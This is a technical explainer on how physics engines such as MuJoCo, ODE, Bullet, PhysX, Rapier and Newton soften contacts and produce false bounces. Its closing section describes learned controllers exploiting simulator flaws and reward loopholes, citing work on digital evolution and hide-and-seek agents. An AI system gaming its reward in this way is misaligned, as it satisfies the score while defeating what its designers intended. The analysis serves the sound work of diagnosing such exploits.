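With the default solref of 0.02 and 1 and an impedance of 0.95, a body resting on the floor under gravity penetrates it by $9.81 \times 0.05 \times 0.0004$ m, or 0.2 mm. The default impedance is lower than 0.95 at such shallow depths, and solving with the full impedance curve gives 0.37 mm. A time constant of 0.1 s gives 4.9 mm with either calculation.

The resting depth under gravity does not depend on mass, so a 3 kg block and a 300 kg robot both sink 0.2 mm. On the 12,000 N/m penalty spring of the earlier examples, the block sinks 2.5 mm and the robot a quarter of a metre. The formula supports this independence only for loads that grow in proportion to mass, as gravity does, although MuJoCo's manual describes it as holding under any constant external load. For a contact that carries a force $f$, the depth is $R f / k$, and $R$ is large for light bodies.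 A 3 kg block pressed down with an extra 10 N sinks a further 0.07 mm, but a 20 g object pressed onto a table with 10 N sinks about 10 mm, which may be more than half its thickness.

The same calculation applies at a fingertip, because a squeezed object has a small mass and a large force on it. This gives a rough estimate of the quantity that Abuelsamen did not find reported in any paper, though only for default settings and a hard squeeze.

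The number of contact points also affects how deep an object sinks. A box resting on four corners has four contacts, each with its own regulariser and a quarter of the load, so by the formula it sinks a quarter as deep as it would on a single point. In April 2026 the developers enabled by default a collision routine that returns several points for many pairs of meshes and boxes, where the older default returned one. A mesh part resting flat on a box should therefore sink less in newer versions, even with the same solref and solimp.

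Friction is soft in the same way. Sideways motion has no overlap to correct, so the reference acceleration contains only damping, and a steady sideways load produces a steady slide. With the elliptic friction option and default settings, the formula gives a downhill creep of about 1.8 mm/s for a block on a 10° slope, even when friction is strong enough to hold it. One MuJoCo setting makes friction harder than contact in the normal direction, and a pass called Noslip recomputes the friction forces as if the contact were hard. The manual warns that Noslip is ad hoc and can cause instability where many contacts interact.

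### Depth and bounce on landing

Solref sets the spring and the damper. In the usual format, MuJoCo derives them as

$$b = \frac{2}{d_w\,T}, \qquad k = \frac{d(\delta)}{d_w^2\,T^2\,\zeta^2}.$$

The weighted average multiplies both the stiffness and the damping by the impedance $d$. Where $d$ is at its full value, the effective stiffness is $1/(T\zeta)^2$ and the effective damping is $2/T$. At the default solref these are 2,500 per second squared and 100 per second, which gives a critically damped spring with a natural frequency of 50 radians per second. Where $d$ is lower, the damping ratio stays the same and the time constant is longer.

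A block that lands on this contact at 2 m/s sinks 15 mm. In general, a block sinks $v_0 T/e$ into a critically damped contact, where $v_0$ is the landing speed and $e$ is 2.718, the base of natural logarithms. This depth does not depend on the impedance or the time step. That fits the Atlas drop in the Dojo paper, where a shorter step did not make the simulated feet sink less. A modeller therefore cannot harden a landing through solimp. Raising the impedance to its limit of 0.9999 reduces the resting overlap to less than a thousandth of a millimetre, but a foot that lands at 2 m/s still sinks 15 mm, so the floor would seem hard to someone who checked only a standing robot.

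The default contact hardly bounces. Without gravity, the exact solution for critical damping has the block leaving the floor at 0.14 of its landing speed. In MuJoCo, gravity prevents even this small bounce. The contact force reaches zero only if the reference acceleration is downward and greater than gravity's. As the block rises out of the 15 mm dent, the reference motion slows it by at most about 5 m/s², so the force never reaches zero and the block rises to its resting depth without leaving the floor. By the same formulas, this holds for any passive landing slower than about 3.7 m/s, the speed reached in a 70 cm fall.

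Lowering the damping ratio $\zeta$ makes the contact bounce by stiffening the spring. The damping $b$ does not depend on $\zeta$, so it stays the same. At a damping ratio of 0.3, the stiffness is 11 times the default. The block sinks only 8 mm and leaves at 0.45 times its landing speed, which matches the restitution formula for a contact that can only push.

MuJoCo has a second solref format, called direct, that lets users change the damping alone. Both numbers are negative in this format, so $-2500, -100$ means a stiffness of 2,500 and a damping of 100, which is equivalent to the default. The resting overlap is $g(1-d)$ divided by the stiffness. Zero damping gives a fully elastic bounce, which the usual format cannot express. The manual recommends the direct format for fitting a model to measurements.

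| solref | Resting overlap | Deepest overlap after landing at 2 m/s | Restitution without gravity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02, 1 (default) | 0.20 mm | 15 mm | 0.14 |
| 0.1, 1 | 4.9 mm | 74 mm | 0.14 |
| 0.02, 0.3 | 0.02 mm | 8 mm | 0.45 |
| −2500, −30 | 0.20 mm | 27 mm | 0.45 |
| −2500, 0 | 0.20 mm | 40 mm | 1 |

The table assumes a constant impedance of 0.95 and a time step short enough not to affect the results. The third and fourth rows have the same damping ratio and the same bounce, but the landing penetrates more than three times as deep in the fourth. In the last row, the bounce loses no energy.

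Learned controllers are known to exploit weak damping, as the jumping policies of Schwarke and colleagues did, although with a penalty spring and not in MuJoCo. The traps described next are only possible exploits. They follow from MuJoCo's documentation and from arithmetic on its formulas, and the documentation reports no controller that has learned to use them.

### A time constant shorter than two steps

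MuJoCo's ordinary integrators, including the default one, compute the contact force from the depth and speed at the start of the step and hold it constant for the whole step. In the first step, the damper therefore changes the body's velocity by $2h/T$ times the landing speed, where $h$ is the timestep and $T$ is the time constant. When the time constant is exactly two steps, the damper stops the body. When it is shorter, the damper reverses the motion. With $T = h$ and critical damping, the damper reverses the full landing speed, and the spring can add as much again. The body then leaves at one to two times its landing speed, with up to four times the energy.

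MuJoCo prevents this by default with a safeguard named refsafe. According to MuJoCo's *XML Reference*, refsafe raises any active contact's time constant to two time steps if the modeller sets it lower. With critical damping and a time constant of exactly two time steps, a body rebounds with at most a quarter of its landing speed.

MuJoCo makes this substitution without warning. At the default time step of 2 ms, a modeller who sets a time constant of 1 ms to imitate steel gets 4 ms. If someone later runs the same model at a time step of 20 ms to save computation, the default time constant rises from 20 ms to 40 ms and the resting overlap quadruples. Changing the time step can therefore change how soft the floor is. MuJoCo also has a setting that overrides solref and solimp for all contacts at once, which is useful for testing a controller on a harder floor, but refsafe limits that too unless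 the time step is also reduced.

Refsafe looks only at the time constant, and a low damping ratio can make the spring too stiff on its own. Take a solref of 0.02 and 0.3 with a time step of 10 ms. The time constant is exactly two steps, so refsafe leaves it alone. Suppose a block lands at 2 m/s and is 20 mm deep at the first check. The damper removes all of its speed, and the spring then gives it an outward speed of

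$$\frac{h\,\delta}{T^2\zeta^2} = \frac{0.01 \times 0.02}{0.0004 \times 0.09} = 5.6 \text{ m/s}.$$

The block leaves with nearly eight times the energy it had on arrival. The shallower the block is at the first check, the smaller the gain, and a block that is barely inside the floor hardly rebounds. Averaged over all possible depths, the energy is multiplied by about 2.6, and nearly two-thirds of landings gain speed. With the same solref at the default 2 ms step, the block leaves at between 0.40 and 0.49 of its landing speed, close to the 0.45 in the table. A modeller who added some bounce at the default step and then lengthened the step would therefore create a floor that adds energy, even with the safeguard switched on.

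The direct format has no time constant, so refsafe does not apply to it. The quantity to check is $s$ from the previous section, the stiffness times the square of the time step. With a 2 ms step, an undamped contact with a stiffness of 2,500 has $s = 0.01$, and a landing can gain at most about 0.25%. A stiffness of 400,000 gives $s = 1.6$, the value that produced gains of up to 54% in that section's worked example.

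### Two surfaces, one set of numbers

Solref and solimp are set on each collision shape, which MuJoCo calls a geom, and every contact involves two geoms. If one geom has a higher priority setting, its values apply. Otherwise MuJoCo averages the two geoms' values, weighted by a third setting called solmix. For example, if a modeller gives a rubber foot a time constant of 0.1 s and leaves the floor at 0.02 s, the contact gets 0.06 s with equal weights, and the foot sinks 1.8 mm into the floor at rest instead of 4.9 mm. To avoid this, the modeller has to raise the foot's priority or explicitly define the contact pair with its own values.

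If either geom uses the direct format, averaging would make no sense, so MuJoCo takes the smaller of the two values for each number separately. Because the numbers are negative, this selects the larger stiffness and the larger damping, which can come from different geoms. For example, if a modeller makes a ball fully elastic with $-10000, 0$ and gives the floor $-2500, -100$, the contact gets $-10000, -100$. Its damping ratio is 0.5, and the ball keeps 30% of its speed after a bounce instead of all of it.

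Each geom can also have a margin, a distance from its surface at which contact begins. According to MuJoCo's *Changelog*, the margins of two geoms have been added together since version 3.5.0 in February 2026, while earlier versions used the larger one. Two shapes with 1 mm margins now start pushing on each other when they are 2 mm apart, instead of 1 mm. MuJoCo measures the depth in all the formulas above from the edge of the margin, so the floor can support a foot with a margin on its sole without the two touching.

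A controller can choose which part of the body touches the ground, even though it cannot edit these settings. If the modeller has tuned the feet but left the knees or elbows at the defaults, the same floor behaves differently depending on which part touches it, and the reward may not steer the robot towards using its feet.

### Posture and the estimate of inertia

MuJoCo scales its contact spring by mass so that one solref gives the same behaviour for heavy and light bodies. This should stop a robot from changing its bounce by changing its posture. On a penalty spring it can do so, because posture changes the effective mass, and a fourfold rise in effective mass raises the restitution of a critically damped contact from 0.14 to 0.30. However, MuJoCo's scaling depends on $\hat{A}$, which it only approximates by default.

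MuJoCo's compiler computes the estimate once, with the robot in the initial pose of the model file, and keeps it for the rest of the simulation. MuJoCo's manual lists three problems with the estimate. It does not account for the current pose, it averages over directions even though a foot may be much easier to move sideways than up, and it treats the two bodies in a contact as independent even when joints connect them.

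If the effective mass at a single contact is four times what the compiler assumed, an impedance of 0.95 acts like 0.83. The resting overlap under gravity quadruples from 0.2 mm to 0.8 mm, but the damping ratio falls only from 1 to 0.93, and the restitution rises only from 0.14 to 0.15. A controller therefore gains very little bounce by changing posture at the default impedance. At an impedance of 0.5, the same change of posture raises the restitution from 0.14 to 0.24.

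According to the manual, the errors are usually modest but grow for long chains of joints far from the initial pose. In severe cases the average comes out near zero, the regulariser vanishes and the simulation diverges. Version 3.9.0, released in May 2026, added an option, diagexact, that computes the exact value in the current pose at each step. It requires some extra computation and is off by default.

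MuJoCo also leaves out the part of a contact point's acceleration that comes from the motion of the joints, which is present even when no joint is speeding up. In April 2026 it began to include this part for welds and for bodies pinned together, but it still omits it for contacts because the geometry of a moving contact is harder to differentiate. For a leg half a metre long that swings over its foot at 4 radians per second, the centripetal part alone is 8 m/s², about 80% of gravity. The manual calls the resulting error a velocity-dependent bias, and it should matter most in fast running.

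### A surface without a memory

Physically, the second term in the minimised cost behaves like the inertia of a thin deformable layer between the two bodies, and the reference acceleration describes how that layer springs back when nothing touches it. MuJoCo assumes that the layer's deformation always equals the current overlap, so the layer regains its shape the moment the bodies separate. A complete simulation would instead track the layer's position and speed.

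The manual illustrates what this leaves out with a finger that pushes into a soft material, withdraws faster than the material can recover, and pushes again. The second push would meet a dent in a real material, but in MuJoCo it meets the surface at its original height.

The solref setting determines how long a dent should last. With the default values, a surface pressed in by 10 mm and then released would still be about 7 mm down after 20 ms and 2 mm down after 60 ms. A walking robot puts the same foot down only a few times per second, so the surface would have recovered between steps. Leaving out this gradual recovery matters when a foot or finger taps many times in a tenth of a second, or when the settings are soft. With a time constant of 0.1 s, about a fifth of the dent would remain after 300 ms. A policy could learn a rapid stamp or a vibrating grip that gets full support from the surface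 at every touch, where real foam would still be compressed. This exploit would be hard to notice because each contact looks correct on its own.

### The discrete integrator

Whether a contact creates energy also depends on the integrator, the routine that turns accelerations into new speeds and positions. For example, MuJoCo 3.7.0, released in April 2026, introduced a more accurate way to integrate the rotation of free bodies, such as an object that a hand might turn. The method assumed that outside forces stay constant over a step. Four weeks later, the developers reported that this assumption causes energy gain when a body is in contact. They restricted the method in May and replaced it in July.

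In September 2026, they added an integrator named discrete, which a user has to select. The older integrators first solve for the contact forces at the current instant and then advance the state. The discrete integrator does both in one calculation, using the contact's depth and speed at the end of the step. It also treats the robot's springs, dampers and position-controlled motors as extra inertia by replacing the mass matrix $M$ with $M + hD + h^2K$, where $D$ collects the damping and $K$ the stiffness.

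For one block, with an impedance close to 1, a downward speed $v$ becomes

$$v' = \frac{v - h\,k\,\delta}{1 + h\,b + h^2 k}$$

after one step in contact. The denominator grows with the stiffness and the damping, so neither can throw the block out with unlimited speed, and the damper can slow the block but never reverse it. The spring still can. At the first check a block can be as deep as $hv$, and then the numerator is $v(1 - h^2k)$, which becomes negative when $h^2k$ exceeds 1. Since $k = 1/(T\zeta)^2$, this happens when $T\zeta$ is less than $h$, the threshold that the manual gives for a rebound on impact.

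Under the discrete integrator, refsafe compares $T\zeta$ with one time step, whereas before it compared $T$ with two. If $T\zeta$ is smaller, refsafe substitutes the stiffest spring that does not rebound at that step and keeps the modeller's damping ratio. This rule applies to the contact with solref 0.02 and 0.3 at a 10 ms step, because $T\zeta$ is 6 ms. Even with refsafe off, the block that left at 5.6 m/s under the old integrator would leave at only about 0.9 m/s, after three steps.

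Switching refsafe off can cause false bounces, though. As the time constant goes to zero, the formula above tends to $v' = -\delta/h$, which removes the whole overlap in one step. This is position correction with a fraction of 1, and a block that was $hv$ deep leaves at its full landing speed. The manual describes this limit as a rigid constraint, but a landing foot would rebound at anywhere from zero to its full landing speed, depending on its depth.

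The new integrator also adds unrequested damping, which grows with $h/T$. A contact fitted to a real material at a short time step will therefore bounce less at a longer one. The reported acceleration also becomes the average over the step, which changes the simulated forces that users compare with sensor readings. The manual still recommends another integrator for most models and suggests this one where stiff springs or position-controlled motors interact with contacts. Many legged robots used to train policies fit that description, but the manual reports no test of the integrator with a learned controller.

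Changes of this kind also affect other simulators that use the same parameters. Genesis follows the solref and solimp convention, according to its *Rigid constraint model*, and Newton converts its own stiffness and damping into a solref. Someone who sets Newton's damping to zero to get an elastic bounce instead gets MuJoCo's default contact, which hardly bounces, according to Newton's *MuJoCo Integration*.

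## How do other engines push overlapping bodies apart?

MuJoCo separates bodies with a damped spring whose strength scales with their mass. Some engines use springs whose strength doesn't depend on mass. Others calculate the speed that would clear an overlap and apply it directly to the body, and not all of them remove it afterwards. A foot can bounce falsely in any of these engines, but the cause and the setting that prevents it differ.

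### Springs in newtons per metre

Warp is NVIDIA's framework for writing simulations that run on graphics processors. Its rigid-body simulator put penalty springs at contacts, as did dFlex, an older NVIDIA simulator. Newton has since replaced Warp's simulator and keeps the springs as one of several options. According to Newton's 2025 documentation, each surface has a stiffness, a damping value and a coefficient of restitution. Only the solvers with springs use the stiffness and damping, and only XPBD, a different solver, uses the restitution. Setting restitution to zero therefore has no effect in a solver with springs, where the spring and damper still determine how the body bounces.

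The stiffness and damping do not scale with mass, so one pair of values cannot suit bodies of different mass. With the 12,000 N/m spring from the earlier examples, a damping of 380 newton-seconds per metre is critical for a 3 kg block, which leaves the floor at 0.14 of its landing speed. A 30 kg body on the same floor has a damping ratio of only 0.32. It leaves at 0.43 of its landing speed and sinks 25 mm at rest.

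A 0.3 kg fingertip has the opposite problem. Its damping ratio is 3.2, so it should hardly bounce. But if the engine computes the damping force once and holds it for a 2 ms step, that force changes the fingertip's velocity by 2.5 times its landing speed. The fingertip then leaves at more than 1.5 times its landing speed, with over twice the energy. With a 0.2 ms step, the damper slows it normally. A floor tuned for a robot's feet can therefore make its fingers rebound faster than they landed.

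In Isaac Lab, NVIDIA's framework for training robots in simulation, *Source code for isaaclab_contrib.deformable.newton_manager_cfg* sets the stiffness between cloth particles and rigid shapes to 1,000 N/m by default. The engine then averages this value with the stiffness of the rigid shape. If the shape has a stiffness of 100,000 N/m, the contact stiffness is 50,500 N/m, so the harder surface almost entirely determines the result.

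The engine in *ComFree-Sim* (Borse, Xie and colleagues, 2026) also computes each contact force directly from a spring and a damper, but it multiplies the stiffness and damping by the effective mass at the contact and divides them by the time step. It also uses MuJoCo's impedance curve with the default solimp values. The user sets two numbers for the whole scene. In scenes with many contacts, the engine runs two to three times as fast as MuJoCo's GPU version because it does not solve for all the forces together. False bounces are still possible. The force grows with the speed the body would have without the contact, so if the two numbers are too large, the contact reverses the body's motion instead of stopping it.

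The "spring" mode in Brax, a simulator from Google, uses springs only to hold joints together. At contacts, it applies impulses and corrects the overlap separately, so its false bounces resemble those of ODE and Bullet.

### Impulses and a share of the overlap

ODE (the Open Dynamics Engine), Bullet and PhysX started as engines for animation and games. Borse and colleagues note that plausible-looking motion mattered more in those fields than accurate contact. All three engines find the impulse that stops two bodies from approaching each other, then add a separating speed to remove some of the overlap.

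In ODE, the error reduction parameter (ERP) sets the fraction of the overlap that the engine is meant to remove in each step. ODE's *Manual* gives a default of 0.2 and recommends values from 0.1 to 0.8. Even at a value of 1, the engine's approximations leave some overlap, and the simulation can become unstable.

A second parameter, constraint force mixing or CFM, makes the contact soft by permitting a violation in proportion to the force. Its default is 0.00001 in single precision and 0.0000000001 in double precision. Together the two are equivalent to a spring with stiffness $k$ and damping $c$:

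$$\text{ERP} = \frac{h\,k}{h\,k + c}, \qquad \text{CFM} = \frac{1}{h\,k + c}.$$

Solving for the spring's stiffness and damping gives $k = \text{ERP}/(h\,\text{CFM})$ and $c = (1-\text{ERP})/\text{CFM}$. With the single-precision defaults and a 2 ms step, the stiffness is 10 million N/m and the damping is 80,000 newton-seconds per metre. Increasing the step to 20 ms without changing ERP or CFM reduces the stiffness to a tenth.

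For a 3 kg block, the default spring has a damping ratio of about 7. In continuous time, the block would keep about 0.5% of its landing speed. In ODE it can keep 18%, because the spring is much too stiff to simulate accurately with a 2 ms step. The equivalence holds only if the engine simulates the spring with the same large steps and uses the forces at the end of each step.

Bodies in ODE bounced at zero restitution often enough that its *FAQ* has an entry on the problem. The *FAQ* attributes the bounces to position correction and suggests shorter steps, a higher ERP, or a variable step that the user programs.

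The first two remedies reduce the visible overlap but do little about the rebound speed, since a landing body can still leave at up to the ERP times its landing speed, whatever the step. Raising the ERP from 0.2 to 0.8 clears the overlap sooner, but it lets a foot that lands at 2 m/s leave at up to 1.6 m/s instead of 0.4 m/s. With a variable step, a resting object jitters because the depth at which it settles changes with the step, and according to the manual it may gain energy.

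ODE has no pass that removes the correction speed afterwards. Users can limit that speed, but there is no limit by default. They can also set a surface layer, the depth to which contacts may sink without correction. The default is zero, and the manual suggests about 1 mm to stop resting contacts from flickering on and off. With a 1 mm layer, a foot 4 mm deep would be corrected for only 3 mm, at 0.3 m/s instead of 0.4 m/s for a 2 ms step.

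### Bullet's split impulse

Bullet's version of the position shift, called split impulse, calculates two speeds. The body keeps the speed from the collision. The engine uses the other only to move the body out of the overlap during the current step, then discards it. Autodesk, whose animation software includes Bullet, describes split impulse as useful where objects might start inside one another.

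The header file by Erwin Coumans, Bullet's author, turns split impulse on by default and sets the share of a contact overlap to remove per step at 0.2. In the older Bullet 2.82, the share for split impulse was 0.8, so the same overlap took longer to clear after the change. Bullet applies split impulse only to overlaps deeper than a threshold, which the file sets at −0.04, or 4 cm in a scene measured in metres. At shallower depths it adds the correction to the ordinary velocity, as ODE does.

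A foot that lands at 2 m/s overlaps the floor by at most 4 mm at a 2 ms step, and by at most 33 mm at Bullet's default step of 1/60 of a second. Both overlaps are below the threshold, so the foot can leave at up to 0.4 m/s even with split impulse switched on.

Bullet also throws out bodies that start in deep overlap. Suppose a body rests 41 mm inside a floor and the step is 2 ms. In the first step, split impulse lifts the body by 8 mm without leaving it any speed. The remaining 33 mm overlap is below the threshold for split impulse, so Bullet applies the ordinary correction, which gives the body 3.3 m/s. A body 100 mm deep rises in the same way until it crosses the threshold, then leaves at the same speed. Without split impulse, it would have left at 10 m/s. The default setting therefore limits the worst ejections, but removing the false bounce from ordinary landings requires setting the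 threshold to zero.

### PhysX's two passes

PhysX, the engine used by Isaac Gym and long used by Isaac Lab, applies a similar idea at every overlap depth. NVIDIA's *Simulation* describes two kinds of solver iteration. Position iterations include the overlap correction, and PhysX uses the resulting velocities to move the bodies. Velocity iterations then solve the contacts again without the correction, and the bodies carry the velocities from this second solve into the next step. The defaults are four position iterations and one velocity iteration.

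According to an NVIDIA forum answer, *How are penetration forces calculated in PhysX 4 and 5 for rigid bodies?*, PhysX 4 removes 0.8 of the overlap in each step, while PhysX 5 adapts this share. With a share of 0.8 and a step of 1/120 of a second, the position iterations give a body at rest 10 mm inside the floor a speed of 0.96 m/s, which raises it 8 mm. The velocity iteration can then cancel this speed because the solver may reduce an impulse it has already applied, as long as the total impulse at each contact still pushes the bodies apart.

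One pass is enough to remove the correction speed from a single block. On a robot, changing the impulse at one foot changes the velocity at the others, so one pass may leave some of that speed behind. The forum answer calls the removal "best effort" and warns that with too few iterations the reported contact forces can still include the correction.

PhysX has two solvers, and NVIDIA recommends the newer one, Temporal Gauss-Seidel. It divides the step into one substep per position iteration and moves the bodies after each. If every substep removed 80% of the overlap, 10 mm would shrink to 2, 0.4, 0.08 and 0.02 mm over four substeps, and the correction speed would shrink with it. This explains why NVIDIA says the solver can often run without velocity iterations, unless bodies overlap badly before the simulation starts. Without those iterations, however, the bodies keep whatever correction speed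 is left in the last substep.

The two sets of velocities also make the push harder to notice. A PhysX body can rise 8 mm in one step while its reported velocity is zero, so a check that reads only velocities will miss the push.

### The bounce threshold and the push-out cap

PhysX's bounce threshold also affects how bodies leave a contact. Isaac Lab's *PhysX Configuration* defines it as the relative speed above which contacts bounce, and sets it to 0.2 m/s in an example for a manipulation task. With that value and a restitution of 0.5, a finger that taps an object at 0.19 m/s stays on it, and one that taps at 0.21 m/s rebounds at about 0.1 m/s. Bullet's threshold is 0.2 by default. Both thresholds keep resting objects from rattling by stopping small bounces from restitution, but they do not limit the speed bodies gain when the engine pushes them out of overlap.

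The push-out cap limits that speed. In Isaac Lab, each body has its own cap, `max_depenetration_velocity`, which Isaac Lab's *Source code for isaaclab.sim.schemas.schemas_cfg* leaves unset by default. In experiments by Zhou and colleagues, a cap of 0.1 m/s kept every can in the basket. A cap works whether or not the solver removes the correction speed, because a body that keeps all of it still can't leave faster than the cap.

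If the cap is too low, bodies stay inside one another. Unity, which makes a game engine with a similar setting, warns that large values can make the simulation unstable and small ones may fail to separate the bodies. In a forum post titled *Rigid Body Collision Penetration Issue in Isaac Sim*, a user with a cap of 0.01 m/s reported that a cracker box could stay balanced on an edge or corner after a collision. At that cap, a 10 mm overlap takes a second to clear. The user had also limited the contact impulse and changed several other settings, so the cap may not have been the cause.

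An engine can also prevent the overlap. PhysX gives each shape a contact offset, and NVIDIA's *Advanced Collision Detection* explains that the engine generates contacts as soon as two shapes are closer than the sum of their offsets. The solver can then slow a foot so that it stops at the surface. A foot moving at 2 m/s travels 17 mm in a step of 1/120 of a second, so with a combined offset of 20 mm the engine would generate a contact before the foot touched the surface.

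Isaac Lab also offers an extra stabilisation pass, which it recommends only for time steps longer than about 33 ms. The pass corrupts the contact sensors' force readings, so a reward that uses those readings to penalise hard landings would be inaccurate.

### Softness as a frequency or a time constant

Rapier, an open-source engine used mainly for games, sets contact softness by a natural frequency and a damping ratio. Rapier's *Integration parameters* points out that this makes the softness independent of the colliding masses. The engine's source file *integration parameters* turns the two numbers into an ERP for joints, with $\omega$ for the angular frequency and $h$ for the substep:

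$$\text{ERP} = \frac{h\,\omega}{h\,\omega + 2\zeta}.$$

This is ODE's formula with $k = m\omega^2$ and $c = 2\zeta m\omega$, where the mass cancels. Rapier's contact softness depends on frequency, damping ratio and substep length in a similar way. At 30 Hz, with Rapier's default of four substeps in 1/60 of a second, a damping ratio of 1 gives an ERP of 0.28 and a damping ratio of 5 gives 0.07, so more damping makes the engine push bodies apart more slowly.

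An earlier version of Rapier's *integration parameters* had an ERP of 0.8, a damping ratio of 0.25 and no limit on the correction. Rapier now caps the push-out speed at 3 m/s. A body that kept this speed upward would rise 46 cm, but after each solve Rapier runs one stabilisation iteration by default, without the correction, to remove the added energy. Rapier also tolerates a 5 mm error at contacts, which is small for a game character but large for a fingertip. According to its documentation, the defaults suit games and animation and should be changed for more realistic simulation.

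PhysX has had this type of spring since version 5.1. NVIDIA's *Rigid Body Dynamics* explains that a negative restitution makes a material act as a spring and damper, with the number's magnitude as the stiffness. Changing a restitution of 0.5 to −0.5 therefore creates a spring of 0.5 N/m, which is too weak to hold up most objects. The velocity iterations don't remove the spring's push, so the rebound lasts, as it should for a spring.

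An optional flag makes the PhysX spring independent of mass. Its stiffness is then $(2\pi/T)^2$, where NVIDIA calls $T$ the time constant. MuJoCo defines its time constant differently, and its effective stiffness at critical damping is $1/T^2$. With $T = 0.02$ s, the stiffness is 2,500 per second squared in MuJoCo and nearly 99,000 in PhysX, so copying the time constant from one engine to the other changes the stiffness by a factor of about 40.

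In addition to the settings it shares with MuJoCo, Genesis has a lower bound on the time constant, set to 0.01 s by default. A contact at that bound responds twice as fast as one with MuJoCo's default time constant, so a foot that lands at 2 m/s sinks 7 mm instead of 15 mm. MuJoCo's rule is that the time constant should cover at least two steps, so 0.01 s suits steps of up to 5 ms.

### What Newton's conversion loses

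Newton lets a user choose between solvers, and the same surface can behave differently under each. In Isaac Lab, the default solver for Newton is a version of MuJoCo. For this solver, Newton converts its stiffness and damping into a time constant and a damping ratio. Inverting MuJoCo's formulas, with an impedance close to 1, gives

$$T = \frac{2}{c}, \qquad \zeta = \frac{c}{2\sqrt{k}}.$$

These formulas omit mass because solref has no parameter for it. On an ordinary penalty spring, a stiffness of 12,000 and a damping of 380 critically damp a 3 kg block. After the conversion, the damping ratio is 1.7 for every body, the same as the spring would give a 1 kg block. Entering a rubber sole's measured stiffness in newtons per metre would therefore produce the wrong softness for most robots.

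The fallback to MuJoCo's default contact causes a larger jump. In Newton 1.0.0, it also applies to zero stiffness and to negative values. With a stiffness of 2,500, lowering the damping from 100 to 1 raises the restitution from 0.14 to 0.97, but lowering the damping from 1 to 0 returns the restitution to 0.14. For joint limits, Newton passes the values to MuJoCo in the direct format, where zero damping means no damping. The Newton 1.2.0 documentation still names the conversion routine but no longer mentions the fallback.

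The conversion leaves out restitution. NVIDIA's *Public API for module isaacsim.physics.newton* lists a restitution setting for Newton in Isaac Sim, NVIDIA's robot simulator. But in *Physics Material Restitution in Newton Physics in 6.0.1*, a user reported dropping a sphere from one metre with restitution set to 1.0 on both surfaces. It bounced "just a little bit", and changing the restitution made no difference. MuJoCo's default contact should produce the same small bounce, since a passive body begins to leave the floor after a fall of 70 cm, slightly less than the metre in this test.

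A solver can also remove contact margins. Isaac Lab's *Source code for isaaclab_newton.physics.newton_manager_cfg* sets the margin to zero by default, but warns that lightweight robots then fail to learn to walk on rough terrain made of triangles, and suggests 10 mm. In version 1.2.0, Newton's MuJoCo solver sets every margin in the model to zero, with a warning, if MuJoCo detects the collisions and the scene contains even one box. Adding a crate to a training scene could therefore remove the margin that the robot needs on the terrain.

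### Settings and their effect on bounce

The table gives each engine's default where its documentation states one. "More" and "less" refer to how much a body rebounds when it lands on the contact.

| Setting | Meaning | Effect on bounce when raised |
|---|---|---|
| Newton, spring stiffness | Force per metre of overlap | More |
| Newton, spring damping | Force per unit of speed | Less, until the damper reverses a light body within one step |
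| Newton with MuJoCo's solver, damping | Converted into solref | Less, except that version 1.0.0 replaces zero with the default contact |
| ODE, ERP (0.2) | Share of the overlap to remove per step | More |
| ODE, CFM (0.00001 in single precision) | Softness of the contact | Little change at first, then more as the contact becomes a lightly damped spring |
| Bullet, contact ERP (0.2) | Share of the overlap to remove per step | More, wherever the correction enters the velocity |
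| Bullet, split-impulse threshold (−0.04) | Depth beyond which the correction stays out of the velocity | Less as it approaches zero |
| PhysX, velocity iterations (1) | Passes that take the correction speed back | Less |
| PhysX, bounce threshold (0.2 m/s in Isaac Lab's example) | Speed above which restitution applies | Less deliberate bounce, same false bounce |
| Push-out cap (Rapier 3 m/s, ODE unlimited, Isaac Lab unset) | Highest speed the engine may add to clear an overlap | More after deep overlaps |
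| Rapier, contact damping ratio | Damping relative to critical | Less |
| Genesis, time constant (0.01 s) | Shortest time in which a contact recovers | Almost none, but bodies sink deeper |

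## How have controllers used the push to move?

A controller that bounces off a simulated floor has no access to the contact settings. It only issues motor commands, and training reinforces whichever commands raise the score, whether the gain comes from a good stride or from a push that a real floor would not give.

### Why training finds the push

In its simplest form, the adjustment that favours better-than-expected commands follows the rule

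$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,(R-b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a\mid s).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights of the neural network, and $\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ is the probability that the policy issues command $a$ in state $s$. $R$ is the reward that followed, $b$ is the expected reward, and $\alpha$ is a small number that sets the size of the adjustment.

The rule has no term for where the reward came from. Suppose a robot gets 10 cm further than usual in each of two attempts, once because it took a longer stride and once because the floor returned 3 J that it should have absorbed. $R-b$ is the same both times, so training reinforces both sets of commands. If the reward also penalizes motor effort, the attempt with the bounce gets a higher reward, because the floor supplied energy that the motors would otherwise have supplied.

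Evolutionary search has the same weakness. It scores a population of controllers, and sometimes of bodies too, then copies the best with random changes and repeats. In *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), Lehman, Clune and colleagues collected first-hand accounts of what such searches produced. They argue that exploiting a loophole in the score is often simpler than doing what the researcher intended, and that search can amplify even minor flaws in a simulator's physics.

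A search finds common flaws sooner than rare ones. On a floor that is bouncy everywhere, every footfall returns energy, so the policy encounters the effect in its first attempts. Other errors need a rare coincidence, such as two corners touching at a particular angle, so finding them depends on how much the policy practices. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained simulated agents to play hide-and-seek, and one strategy appeared only after about 380 million games. At 240 steps per game, that is about 91 billion steps, so an accident with a one-in-a-billion chance per step would have happened about 90 times. The agent must also be able to repeat the accident, or later updates will erase what it learned.

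Some newer methods use a differentiable simulator to compute the gradient, or slope, of the reward, which the training algorithm follows instead of depending on accidents. On a penalty spring of 12,000 N/m, pressing a foot 1 mm deeper raises the normal force by 12 N, and the gradient calculation includes this relation. If a deeper landing would earn more reward, the algorithm can find that direction from a single attempt.

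Designers mostly see the score and, as Lehman and colleagues note, are often unaware of a flaw in the simulator until a controller uses it. Controllers also exploit flaws unrelated to contact. In *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap for Athletic Loco-Manipulation*, Fey (2025) names exploitation as one of two main difficulties in training a robot on task rewards alone, and counters it with a motor model learned from real-world data.

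### A quadruped on a springy floor

The best-measured case of a policy that moves by bouncing comes from a 2024 study by Schwarke and colleagues. They set out to test whether gradients from a differentiable simulator help a robot learn to walk, given that its feet keep touching and leaving the ground. They wrote a simulator with several contact models and trained a four-legged robot on flat ground with each.

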